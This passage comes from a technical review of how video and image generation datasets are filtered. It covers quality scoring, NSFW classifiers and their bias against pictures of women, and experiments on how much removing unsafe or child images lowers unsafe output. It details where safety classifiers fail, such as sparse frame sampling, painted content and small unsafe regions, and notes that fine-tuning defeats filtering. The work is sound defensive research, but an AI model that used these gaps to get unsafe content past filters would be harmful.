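Pairs of this kind stop people's preference for food over car parks from entering the data directly, but the two subjects can still have different average scores. A network could order every pair correctly while scoring food from 5 to 7 and car parks from 3 to 5, and a cut-off of 5 would then remove nearly all the car parks. A separate cut-off for each subject would prevent that. HaCohen and colleagues report no comparison with the standard predictor. Viewers preferred LTX-Video to similar-sized models in 85% of text-to-video comparisons, but the models differed in much more than their aesthetic filter.

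Wang and colleagues replaced all the cut-offs with one "training suitability" score. Eight experts rated each of 200,000 videos from 1 to 5 for movement, picture quality and freedom from effects, subtitles and logos. Some experts were stricter than others, so the team put their marks on a common scale before averaging them. The team then trained a network to predict the average from the video and its conventional scores. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' marks, compared with 0.86 for DOVER, the technical-quality model used in *Open-Sora Plan*.

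The argument for a single score is that separate cut-offs automatically reject a clip with one weakness, even though it may still be worth keeping. Wang and colleagues also argue that small mistakes in several cut-offs add up, but the effect in their own figures is modest. Moving the clarity cut-off by 10% made the filter misjudge 250,000 of the 48 million clips, and moving all three cut-offs made it misjudge 340,000, or 0.7%.

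The new score has tastes of its own. The experts' instructions rewarded "vividly saturated colors" and large movements, so the network may well repeat the old predictor's preference for striking pictures. The effect on movement is visible in the text-to-video models that the team trained on each pool. These are some of the VBench measures behind the totals given earlier, where higher is better except that dynamic degree only measures how many videos move:

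| VBench measure | Unfiltered | Hand-set cut-offs | Learned score | Unfiltered, with scores as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 42.2 | 40.3 | 57.5 | 98.3 |
| Temporal flickering | 98.6 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 92.1 |
| Aesthetic quality | 48.1 | 46.8 | 48.3 | 52.7 |
| Object class | 54.5 | 48.6 | 47.4 | 77.3 |
| Human action | 51.8 | 47.0 | 48.8 | 82.8 |

The learned score raised the dynamic degree by 15 points and barely changed aesthetic quality. Both filters made the model worse at generating the requested objects and actions, perhaps because the filters removed clips that showed those objects and actions. Each column comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

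### Asking a vision-language model, or a person

Some 2026 pipelines, including those of *Motif-Video 2B* and *SymphoMotion*, use a vision-language model as a judge. Unlike CLIP similarity, such a model can process several frames together and answer a specific question, such as whether a door is opening or closing. Little published evidence shows how often these judgements are right or whether they lead to better generated video.

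People still make the final selection for some small datasets. In *VideoWeave*, Xiang, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe 80,000 videos that passed automated filters for visual, motion, geometric and semantic quality and then expert review. The team wanted to teach a video model to keep scenes consistent in three dimensions, so it looked for pronounced camera movement, including pans and fly-throughs. Lin and colleagues, who gave more weight to foreground movement in their final selection, would have scored some of those clips lower. Whether a filtering decision is a mistake therefore depends partly on what the model is for.

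Human review is too slow for pretraining datasets. The *SymphoMotion* reviewers took about 12 seconds per clip. At that pace, one person would need roughly 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work, to review 50 million clips.

### Keeping the clip and giving the model its score

A developer can also keep imperfect clips in the training data and give the model each clip's scores. Ge and colleagues and the *Open-Sora 2.0* team put the motion score in the caption. Wang and colleagues instead turn each clip's scores into embeddings and add them to the signal that indicates how much noise the clip contains. They report that this adds no computation to the diffusion model.

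The last column of the table shows the results of doing this with the unfiltered pool. The dynamic degree more than doubled, and the scores for objects and human actions rose by 23 and 31 points, far more than with either filter, but the videos flickered more. Wang and colleagues think the scores help the model distinguish good clips from poor ones. Part of the gain may instead come from asking for high scores at generation time, since VBench's object detector can more easily recognise a prominent subject in a clear picture. Generating the same videos with average scores would help separate the two explanations.

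The precision of the control depends on what the score measures. In an example from *Open-Sora 2.0*, raising the motion score increased both the movement in the scene and the movement of the camera, so a user can't use that score alone to request a lively street filmed from a tripod. Using a prompt about waves on a beach, Wang and colleagues compared putting the motion score in the caption with supplying it through their direct input. Changing the score in the caption also altered the video's style, while the direct input kept motion and style more separate. Ge and colleagues report an improvement in control but give no figures for it.

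Score conditioning doesn't remove a scorer's bias, but it makes the bias easier to avoid. A model conditioned on scores from LAION's aesthetic predictor will probably favour painterly landscapes and strong contrast when a user asks for the highest score. The user can ask for a lower score to get something plainer, because the training data still includes the ordinary footage that a filter would have removed.

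Using quality scores as a model input instead of a filter also leaves unsafe clips in the training data. Filtering by the learned score in *Koala-36M* would have removed some violence and gore, but the model trained on all 48 million clips had no such screening. A developer who uses scores as input therefore still needs a separate filter for unsafe content.

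## How do NSFW classifiers decide, and what do they miss?

To filter unsafe clips, developers usually run image classifiers on a few frames. In published tests, these classifiers miss between almost none and more than half of unsafe images, and they wrongly flag images of women more often than images of men. Few tests use video, so the error rates below are for images unless stated otherwise.

### From picture to score

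Many NSFW classifiers reuse CLIP, including the one LAION supplies with LAION-5B, its collection of web images. That classifier is a small network, trained on about 242,000 images, that turns an image's CLIP embedding into an NSFW score from 0 to 1 (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, 2024). *DataComp* (2023) describes a modified version trained on 682,000 images, roughly half of them NSFW. The modified version classified 97.4% of test images correctly, compared with 96.1% for LAION's original.

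The safety checker that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP, but nobody had to train it. It holds embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_{17}$ of 17 unsafe concepts, which its developers have not disclosed, and flags a picture with embedding $v$ if

$$\max_{k}\,\cos(v,t_k)>\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the cut-off. A picture close to any one of the concepts is enough to trigger it.

Other developers train an image network specifically for the task. *Kairos* filters web video with one from Falconsai. This model is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and analyzes how they relate to one another, and it labels each picture safe or unsafe. NudeNet, another widely used tool, draws boxes around body parts, and the user chooses which parts count. In *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of image generators, a picture counts as unsafe if NudeNet finds any of five exposed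 body parts with a confidence of at least 0.2. A sex scene without visible nudity would count as safe under that rule.

A vision-language model can apply a written policy. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained two models to do this, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their policy has nine categories, including nudity, violence and self-harm, and lists what pictures in each may and may not show. The models return a rating, a category and a written reason. To make them follow the policy instead of just recognising nudity, the team reused some unsafe training pictures, labelling them "safe" under a policy that allowed their category. A developer can therefore permit nudity in medical footage by editing the policy.

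On LlavaGuard's own test of 824 pictures, the larger LlavaGuard model detected 91% of the unsafe ones, and 88% of the pictures it flagged were unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o detected 56% of the unsafe pictures, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 detected less than 1%. The comparison favours LlavaGuard because its training pictures came from the same collection as the test pictures and were labelled under the same scheme.

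Such judges are slow. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) timed several classifiers on one GPU and measured 7.3 milliseconds per picture for the Falconsai model and 4.1 seconds for the larger LlavaGuard. Scoring three frames from each of 100 million clips would take about 600 GPU-hours with the first and 345,000 with the second. A developer could run the fast classifier first and send only doubtful clips to the judge, but unsafe clips that the fast classifier confidently passed would never reach the judge.

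### From frames to a clip

To filter *MiraData*, a video dataset with unusually long clips, Ju, Gao and colleagues ran the Stable Diffusion checker on eight evenly spaced frames per video. The clips average 72 seconds, so there are about nine seconds between checked frames. *Kairos* describes its NSFW step but gives no cut-off. *Vidu S2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on real-time video generation, lists "content safety" among six filters but doesn't name a classifier.

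The software can combine frame scores by taking their mean, as with aesthetic scores, or their maximum, which is stricter here because a high NSFW score counts against a clip. If three frames score 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, the mean is 0.33 and the maximum is 0.95, so with a cut-off of 0.5 only the maximum removes the clip. Data-Juicer's recipe uses the mean. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the maximum as the usual rule for checking generated videos.

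Using the maximum frame score also produces more false alarms as more frames are sampled. If each frame of a safe clip has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, a clip with eight sampled frames could have up to about a 15% chance of being wrongly flagged.

Neither rule helps if the software never samples the unsafe part. Suppose a tenth of a clip is unsafe and the software draws three frames at random. The chance that all three miss it is

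$$(1-0.1)^3\approx 0.73$$

or 73%. Eight random frames would miss it 43% of the time, and bringing the risk below 5% would take 29. Even spacing works better if the unsafe tenth is one continuous stretch. Starting from a random point, three evenly spaced frames miss it 70% of the time, eight miss it 20% of the time, and ten always catch it.

The same mismatch between frames and videos can put wrong labels in a classifier's training data. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) took a frame every five seconds from the middle 80% of pornographic videos and labelled each one NSFW. A recheck found nothing unsafe in 11,150 of the 114,368 frames, or about 10%. A classifier trained on the original labels would have learned to flag some harmless pictures.

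Cao and colleagues prove that a checker which ignores the order of frames can't distinguish a harmful video from a harmless shuffled version of it, so it misses harm that lies only in the sequence of events, even if it scores every frame. In their paper on an earlier system, *Vidu S1*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that image models made mistakes on sampled frames because the models lacked information about the whole clip. They added a model that processes the complete video and used it alongside the image models in their filters.

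### Recall, false alarms and what remains

A filter's recall is the share of unsafe clips that it removes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe clips that it removes. If a share $p$ of the original collection is unsafe, recall is $r$ and the false-alarm rate is $a$, then the contamination rate after filtering is

$$c=\frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r)+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

If 1% of 100 million clips are unsafe, a filter with 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate removes 950,000 of the million unsafe clips and leaves 50,000, about 0.05% of the remaining clips. It also removes 1.98 million safe clips. Only about a third of the clips it removes are unsafe, because safe clips originally outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1.

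Rates like these are realistic for easy material. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) reports false-alarm rates of 0 to 5% and miss rates of 0 to 10% for twelve models tested on cartoon nudity. Results are much worse on harder pictures. Panchal and colleagues tested the Falconsai model on 1,054 pictures from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, a public test set, and found that it missed more than 59% of the unsafe ones. They work for a company with a competing product, though they used Falconsai's public model with its default settings. With 41% recall, the filter in the example would leave 590,000 unsafe clips, and contamination would fall only from 1% to 0.6%.

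Frame sampling can reduce recall just as severely. Suppose half of the unsafe clips show unsafe content for only a tenth of their length, and the classifier detects 95% of unsafe frames. With three random frames and the maximum rule, it would catch about 26% of those clips. If it still caught 95% of the others, overall recall would be about 60%, and about 400,000 unsafe clips would stay in the pool instead of 50,000.

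Precision, the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe, falls when unsafe pictures are rarer, so a test-set figure doesn't apply to a training pool. The Falconsai model's precision was 91% in the same test, but 65% of the pictures there were unsafe. The published figures imply that it flagged about 27 of the 371 safe ones, or 7%. If it performed the same way in a collection with 1% unsafe material, only about 5% of its removals would be correct. The real share would probably be higher, because *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gathered its pictures by searching for unsafe keywords, so even the safe ones tend to be borderline. Panchal and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of about 1% on pictures without people.

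Checking a sample by hand gives some idea of a filter's errors on a real dataset. *mOSCAR* (2024), a collection of web documents with images, removed a document only if two detectors both flagged one of its pictures. A manual check found that 63.4% of 1,000 removed pictures were NSFW, and none of 1,000 kept pictures were. Some of the harmless pictures may have been removed because they shared a document with a flagged one.

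Finding no unsafe pictures in a sample of 1,000 is weaker evidence than it seems. If 0.05% of the kept pictures were unsafe, as in the worked example, the sample would contain none 61% of the time. Even at a rate of 0.3%, or 300,000 clips in a pool of 100 million, about one sample in 20 would contain none.

### Drawings, gore and small details

Classifiers trained on photographs have more trouble with generated and painted pictures. Qu and colleagues compared them using the F1 score, which combines recall and precision and is 1 for a perfect classifier. These are their results for sexual content:

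| Classifier | Real-world pictures | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| CLIP-based detector trained on LAION images | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4V, a vision-language model | 0.87 | 0.83 |

To find out why, the team used an image generator to turn unsafe photographs into oil paintings. The classifiers recognised the images as unsafe less often as the painted style grew stronger, although this test used only 17 photographs. Animated or painted nudity may therefore pass a filter that would remove live-action footage of the same scene.

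This weakness also affects measurements of how often models produce unsafe output, which depend on classifying generated images. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion checker matched their verdict on 59% of the images, and OpenAI's moderation tool matched it on 89%.

Violence and horror are even harder for some classifiers to detect. In *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a CLIP-based classifier detected 35% of violent images, and another classifier detected 16% of horror images. A filter that works well on nudity can therefore leave most of the violent or horror content in the training data.

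A classifier that gives a whole picture one score can also miss small unsafe regions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the company addressed this in the classifier that checks its image generator's output. OpenAI made training examples by pasting part of a sexual image over 20% of a harmless one. It also scored three crops of each picture and used the highest score. Of 64 difficult images, the first version of the classifier caught one and the final version caught 50. The false alarm rate on a separate test fell from 22% to 10%, partly because OpenAI had also cleaned the training labels.

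People also disagree about what is unsafe. Three people labelled the UnsafeBench pictures, and their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier with 95% recall therefore catches 95% of what one group of labellers considered unsafe.

### False alarms by gender, skin tone and age

Harmless clips of dancing or light clothing are a known problem for video classifiers. *SafeWatch* (2024) introduces a model that checks videos against a safety policy, and includes such clips in its test set because people easily recognise them as harmless but overly strict models flag them.

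To measure whose pictures are wrongly flagged, Leu and colleagues ran three image classifiers on about 23,000 pictures of people from two public datasets, Google's Conceptual Captions (pictures from the web) and Microsoft's COCO (everyday scenes). Annotators had recorded each person's apparent gender and skin tone and, for the web pictures, age. Leu and colleagues treated every picture as safe, so each flag counted as a false alarm. They used a cut-off of 0.7 for the two classifiers that produce scores and added 11,685 pictures without people for comparison.

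| Pictures | LAION's classifier | Stable Diffusion checker | Older image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0.01% | 1.12% | 0.09% |
| Women, web | 18.53% | 5.55% | 1.25% |
| Men, web | 0.66% | 4.11% | 0.21% |
| Women, COCO | 5.12% | 1.25% | 0.83% |
| Men, COCO | 0.80% | 1.24% | 0.24% |
| Lighter skin, web | 8.35% | 5.19% | 0.73% |
| Darker skin, web | 1.91% | 1.62% | 0.10% |
| Aged 0–14, web | 1.21% | 9.13% | 1.07% |
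| Aged 15–29, web | 12.31% | 6.79% | 0.91% |
| Aged 30–64, web | 3.52% | 3.99% | 0.37% |
| Aged 65 or over, web | 0.00% | 5.83% | 0.00% |

LAION's classifier flagged web pictures of women 28 times as often as those of men. Using it to filter these pictures would reduce the share showing women from 36% to 32%, on top of any loss from caption-match filtering. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing. Leu and colleagues masked parts of the pictures and found that women's faces affected the score most, in one case even though a man in the same picture was wearing much less. The Stable Diffusion checker also flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

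Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes. None of the three classifiers estimates age, so they can't separate illegal images of children from legal pornography.

The web pictures may overstate the gender gap, because some had a more sexual tone and a few of the "false" alarms may have been right. But LAION's classifier also flagged women six times as often as men in COCO. The figures for darker skin come from only 1,048 pictures, and those for people over 65 from 223. Leu and colleagues didn't measure misses, partly because of the ethical problems of collecting NSFW images, so the audit can't show which of the three classifiers is best overall.

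LAION's classifier flagged only one of the 11,685 pictures without people. This fits the suggestion that Data-Juicer's extremely low NSFW cut-off selected partly for clips with fewer people.

### How filtering changed DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI found that filtering training images for NSFW content could change whom an image generator depicts. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one trained on unfiltered images and one on images filtered for violence and sexual content. For the prompt "a ceo", the first generated more men than women, and the second generated almost exclusively men.

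OpenAI then counted words in the captions of its hundreds of millions of training images and found that filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. It suggested that the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers may themselves be biased. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 48%, so this loss doesn't by itself explain the nearly all-male CEOs. The loss may have been larger in some contexts, and guidance may have amplified it.

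The remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal samples of both, and set each image's weight to

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images then show cats. The formula gives a weight of $\frac{1/2}{1/3}=1.5$ for dogs and $\frac{1/2}{2/3}=0.75$ for cats. Each dog image therefore counts twice as much as each cat image, which restores the balance.

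The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule. Every image that passed the filter would then be more common in the filtered dataset by the same factor, so all of them would get the same weight and the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could detect broad groups such as "dogs" but could not predict individual filtering decisions.

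After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. A model fine-tuned with the weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had found bias. But reweighting can't restore a kind of image that the filter removed entirely. It only gives more weight to the pictures of women that remain. The same calculation could be applied to video clips, although OpenAI tested it only on images.

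### Moving the cut-off

NSFW scores have no natural cut-off. *MONET* (2026) filtered an image dataset with three detectors and found that pictures changed gradually from safe to explicit as the scores rose. It set one detector's cut-off by hand, used the recommended value for another, and took the third's yes-or-no answer. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that four other classifiers each flagged between 0.9% and 3.4% of 1.5 million photographs from the filtered dataset.

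As the cut-off gets stricter, the filter usually discards more safe clips for each additional unsafe clip it catches. Suppose that in the earlier example a stricter cut-off raises recall from 95% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%. Unsafe clips left in the data fall from 50,000 to 10,000, while safe clips lost rise from 1.98 million to 9.9 million, which is 198 more safe clips lost for each additional unsafe clip removed.

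*Haste Makes Waste?* used a strict cut-off of 0.2 on LAION's NSFW score and still kept more than 90% of LAION-Pop, a set of popular images. That percentage doesn't show who was in the removed images. A cut-off of 0.2 flags every picture that a cut-off of 0.7 does, so it would flag at least as many harmless pictures of women as Leu and colleagues found at 0.7.

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI prioritized recall because it thought teaching a model something later was easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the most serious material, such as graphic sexual content. This kept more images in the training data and reduced the bias against generating women, but it also meant relying more on prompt and output filters. Developers of open-weight models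 can't be sure that users will keep those filters in place, so they have more reason to use a strict cut-off, even though it removes harmless data.

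## How much safer does removing unsafe data make a generator?

In *No Safe Dose*, the most direct test so far, removing the 1.2% of training images that a classifier had flagged as unsafe lowered an image generator's unsafe output rate from 20.6% to 16.6%. Nine in ten of the test prompts were chosen to elicit unsafe images. On harmless prompts, the rate was about 1% with or without filtering. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on video models, so the findings below concern image models unless the text mentions video.

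In an earlier comparison, OpenAI also found that a GLIDE model trained on filtered images generally produced less explicit or graphic material when asked for it than one trained on unfiltered images. OpenAI gave no rates, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

### One model, four doses

For *No Safe Dose*, researchers collected 7.94 million captioned images, all made by generators such as Flux and Midjourney. The paper's first two authors also led the work on LlavaGuard, which flagged 96,000 of the images (1.2%) as unsafe. One training pool left out the flagged images and another kept them. For two more pools, the team duplicated the flagged images to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%. It then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator from scratch on each pool, with the same settings and random seed, for 100,000 steps of 256 images.

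Each model generated a picture for each of 10,000 prompts: 1,000 harmless ones, and 1,000 "adversarial" ones for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories. Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and their output. LlavaGuard also judged the results:

| Contamination rate | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
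| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The rate for all prompts depends heavily on the share that are adversarial. If only one prompt in ten were adversarial, the first two models would score about 2.9% and 3.1%. This also undermines the team's claim of a "17-fold amplification" from 1.2% contamination to 20.6% unsafe output, because the second figure depends on the choice of prompts. On harmless prompts, the model trained on that pool produced unsafe pictures slightly less often than they occurred in its training data.

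LlavaGuard had both filtered the training data and checked the generated pictures, so the team repeated the check with three other classifiers. The share of pictures flagged as unsafe differed by a factor of two across classifiers, but each flagged the filtered model's pictures least often. Llama Guard 3 flagged 9.2% of the filtered model's pictures and 11.0% of the unfiltered model's. A generator three times as large had almost the same rates as the original, 16.3% with filtering and 19.7% without.

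Training is partly random, so the team also trained five models on each of the first two pools and generated five sets of pictures from each model. The highest of the 25 rates for the filtered pool, 20.1%, was just below the lowest for the unfiltered pool, 20.6%. The averages were 17.7% and 21.8%. But the five filtered models differed considerably, with averages from 14.5% to 19.3%, so the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 6.5 points. (The published grid for each pool has the same figures in its first row as in its first column, so a few of them may be copying errors.)

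The harm rises quickly at first and then levels off. The team fitted this curve to the results, with the contamination rate $p$ and the unsafe output rate $q$ both in percent:

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

The curve reaches half of its possible increase at 1.2%, the level in the original data. It is rough, giving 21.9% at that level instead of the measured 20.6%, but it shows why a filter's recall matters. A filter that caught 95% of the unsafe images would lower the rate to about 16.9%, almost as much as removing all of them would. With the 41% recall that Panchal and colleagues measured for the Falconsai classifier on difficult sexual images, the rate would fall only to about 20.3%.

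### Share of the pool or number of images

A pool with a higher share of unsafe images normally also contains more of them, so the four models above can't show which of the two matters. The team separated them with three smaller pools:

| Pool size | Unsafe images | Contamination rate | Unsafe output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
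| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

Cutting the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,100 made no significant difference to the rate of unsafe output when their share of the training pool stayed the same. Putting the same 96,000 images in a pool one-eighth the size raised the rate by 5.6 percentage points. The 100,000-image pool is an exception, perhaps because such a small pool produces a worse model in general.

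Every model trained on 25.6 million examples, so a model with a 1-million-image pool went through it about 26 times, while one with the full pool went through it about three times. The same 96,000 unsafe images therefore appeared eight times as often in training with the smaller pool. To test whether this repetition explained the result, the team trained another model on a pool with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. By the end, it had trained on about as many unsafe examples as the 1.2% model. Its unsafe output rate barely moved, from 18.4% to 18.8%, and stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% at all eight checkpoints in the second half of training. The 1.2% model's rate was 20.0% on the same prompts. That gap of 1.2 points could be due to chance, but because the rate barely changed with longer training, repetition is an unlikely explanation for the much larger effect.

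This is expected of a model that learns to reproduce the mix of its training pool. A developer can therefore lower the rate by adding harmless images as well as by removing unsafe ones, and the unsafe examples that a filter misses matter more in a small pool. If a filter misses 50,000, they make up 0.05% of a pool of 100 million but 1% of a pool of 5 million.

### Nudity responds more than hate

The overall rate hides large differences between categories. These are the shares of all generated pictures that LlavaGuard assigned to each of six categories:

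| Category | Share of the unsafe training images | Output at 0% | Output at 1.2% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

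Filtering the original pool cut nudity in the generated video by 40% and sexual content by 25%, but violence by only 9%. Hate and self-harm became slightly more common. Across all seven pools, nudity and sexual content rose closely with the contamination rate (rank correlation 0.96), while hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation with it.

The team suggests that a model must see nudity to depict it, whereas a picture becomes hateful or humiliating through its context, which the prompt can supply. That is plausible, but the pool of nearly 8 million images contained only about 3,000 hate images and around 200 self-harm images, so removing them could hardly have had a visible effect. The more contaminated pools don't show whether this explanation is right either, because the team built them by duplicating every category equally. The 9.6% pool contained some 81,000 extra copies of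 the same 200 or so self-harm pictures.

### What remains at zero

The model trained without any flagged images was still far from safe. In a sample of 4,000 prompts taken shortly before training ended, roughly 400 asked for nudity, and LlavaGuard flagged the pictures generated for 154 of them.

One possible reason is that LlavaGuard missed unsafe images when it cleaned the pool. The team therefore built a stricter pool, which admitted an image only if all four classifiers passed it, and also tried real photographs in place of generated pictures:

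| Filter for the pool | Images | Unsafe output rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| All four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| LlavaGuard, smaller sample | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| All four classifiers, smaller sample | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| LlavaGuard, real photographs | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

The stricter filter discarded another 14.7% of the images but lowered the rate of unsafe output only from 16.6% to 13.6%. At least two of the three other classifiers had flagged 1.0% of the images that LlavaGuard passed. The team considers this far too little to explain the remaining unsafe output, yet in its experiment a contamination rate of 1.2% added 4 points. Images that LlavaGuard missed could therefore account for the whole drop. Missed images are a poor explanation for the remaining 13.6%, because all four classifiers would have had to miss them in the training data,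 and LlavaGuard would then have had to recognise the same kind of content in the output.

Some of the remaining flags may be false alarms. A quarter of the way through training, when the pictures were presumably still poor, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the filtered model's output, more than twice the final share. The team also found that too much fine-tuning degraded one model's pictures into visual artifacts, which set off the classifier. A finished model makes fewer malformed pictures, but it probably still makes some.

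The higher rate with real photographs matters for video because most video pools consist of real footage. The rate may have been higher simply because training on photographs made the model's pictures more realistic. A larger share of unsafe images among the photographs doesn't explain it, since the four classifiers agreed on them more often than on the generated images. The experiment had no unfiltered pool of photographs, so it doesn't show how much filtering them helps.

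The text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into embeddings for the generator, makes a larger difference than filtering does. The team repeated the training with CLIP's text encoder and with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP whose developers trained it to weaken its grasp of unsafe concepts:

| Text encoder | Filtered pool | Original pool |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (used in the other tests) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
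| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 3.4 to 4.1 points with every encoder. SafeCLIP lowered it by another 5.1 points compared with ordinary CLIP, the fairest comparison because the two have the same architecture. Combining filtering with SafeCLIP cut the original rate of 20.6% by more than half. CLIP and SafeCLIP had nearly the same picture quality scores, although both scored lower than T5-Gemma on a model of human preferences. Developers also have to choose the encoder early, because a generator trained with one can't easily switch to another.

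The team then looked for a simpler way to get the same benefit from T5-Gemma. It took the average difference between the embeddings of 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts and removed that direction from every prompt:

$$e' = e-(e\cdot u)\,u$$

Here $e$ is the prompt's embedding and $u$ is the "unsafe direction", scaled to length 1. The unsafe output rate was 15.6% before removing this direction and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. T5-Gemma evidently doesn't encode "unsafe" as a single direction that a developer can delete.

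### Unsafe pictures from safe parts

The team thinks the generator still produces some unsafe pictures because it combines parts it learned from safe ones. Training data with nudity removed presumably still includes swimwear, bare shoulders and many kinds of bodies, and data with violence removed still includes knives, people and red liquid.

*No Safe Dose* supports this mostly by ruling out alternatives, though one test result also fits. When the filtered model ran 256 prompts 16 times each, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 40% did in some runs and 2% did in every run. If a few missed training images were responsible, one might expect a small group of prompts to fail almost every time.

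Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Pristine Models* that generators combine things that never appeared together in their training data. They divided ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, into dogs and everything else. They then asked a model trained on all the classes and one trained only on dogs for dogs made of bronze, moss, clay and other materials that were common only outside the dog pictures. They scored the results by similarity to reference pictures. The model trained on all the classes scored 0.77, and the one trained only on dogs scored 0.69. The model trained on all the classes had learned the materials from other objects and could apply them to dogs.

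The same experiment also shows a limit to recombination. The model trained only on dogs almost never produced the other classes when prompted for them, succeeding 0 to 2% of the time, compared with 56 to 67% for the model trained on everything. Pictures of dogs contain nothing the model could recombine into a garbage truck, for example. Filtering is therefore less effective when the remaining examples have more in common with the removed ones, and nudity has a lot in common with ordinary pictures of people.

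### Removing images of children

If a model can combine concepts, removing illegal images from its training data may not stop it from generating similar ones. Some policy proposals therefore call for developers of image generators to remove all images of children from the training data, so that the model can't combine childhood with sexual content. Cretu and colleagues tested how well this works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025). For legal and ethical reasons, they used pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in.

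None of the more than 20 automated methods tested found every image of a child. The best detected 93.9% of them, but also flagged 35% of the images of people that included no child. The chosen filter removed about 27% of each of two public datasets. By the researchers' estimates, it left about 9,800 images of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger. Their share fell from about 7% to 0.6% of the smaller dataset and from 12% to 2% of the larger.

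Cretu and colleagues then trained matching generators on the filtered and unfiltered datasets and asked people to judge the pictures. Filtering made the stand-in significantly harder to obtain, and the people in the pictures looked seven to eight years older on average. But a user needed at most about ten more attempts, according to Koltermann (2026) in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from the research institute CISPA. The filter gave little or no protection once a user had adapted a model with further training.

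Even a perfect filter would not have changed that last result. Cretu and colleagues picked a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing version of Stable Diffusion was trained, so the training data could not have included it. The model failed to generate the character from prompts alone, but after fine-tuning it could do so and could also add glasses to the character. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection in closed models and none in open-weight ones.

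Removing pictures of children from the training data also affected other subjects, because children often appear with them. When prompted for a mother, the filtered models generated older women, usually without the babies that the unfiltered models had added. Playgrounds became harder to generate with only one of the two datasets, probably because every picture in it contained a face, and most faces in playgrounds belong to children. A filter with fewer false alarms removed some of these side effects but created new ones. A general measure of picture quality changed significantly in only two cases, so it detected almost none of these effects.

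The researchers acknowledge that the stand-in may behave differently from the illegal material. They also trained on far smaller datasets than commercial developers use. They expect filtering to be less effective on larger datasets, because more images of children would remain. The results in *No Safe Dose* cast some doubt on that, since the share of unsafe images mattered there rather than their number. A model trained on more data might still be better at combining concepts it has learned.

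### Fine-tuning on harmless pictures

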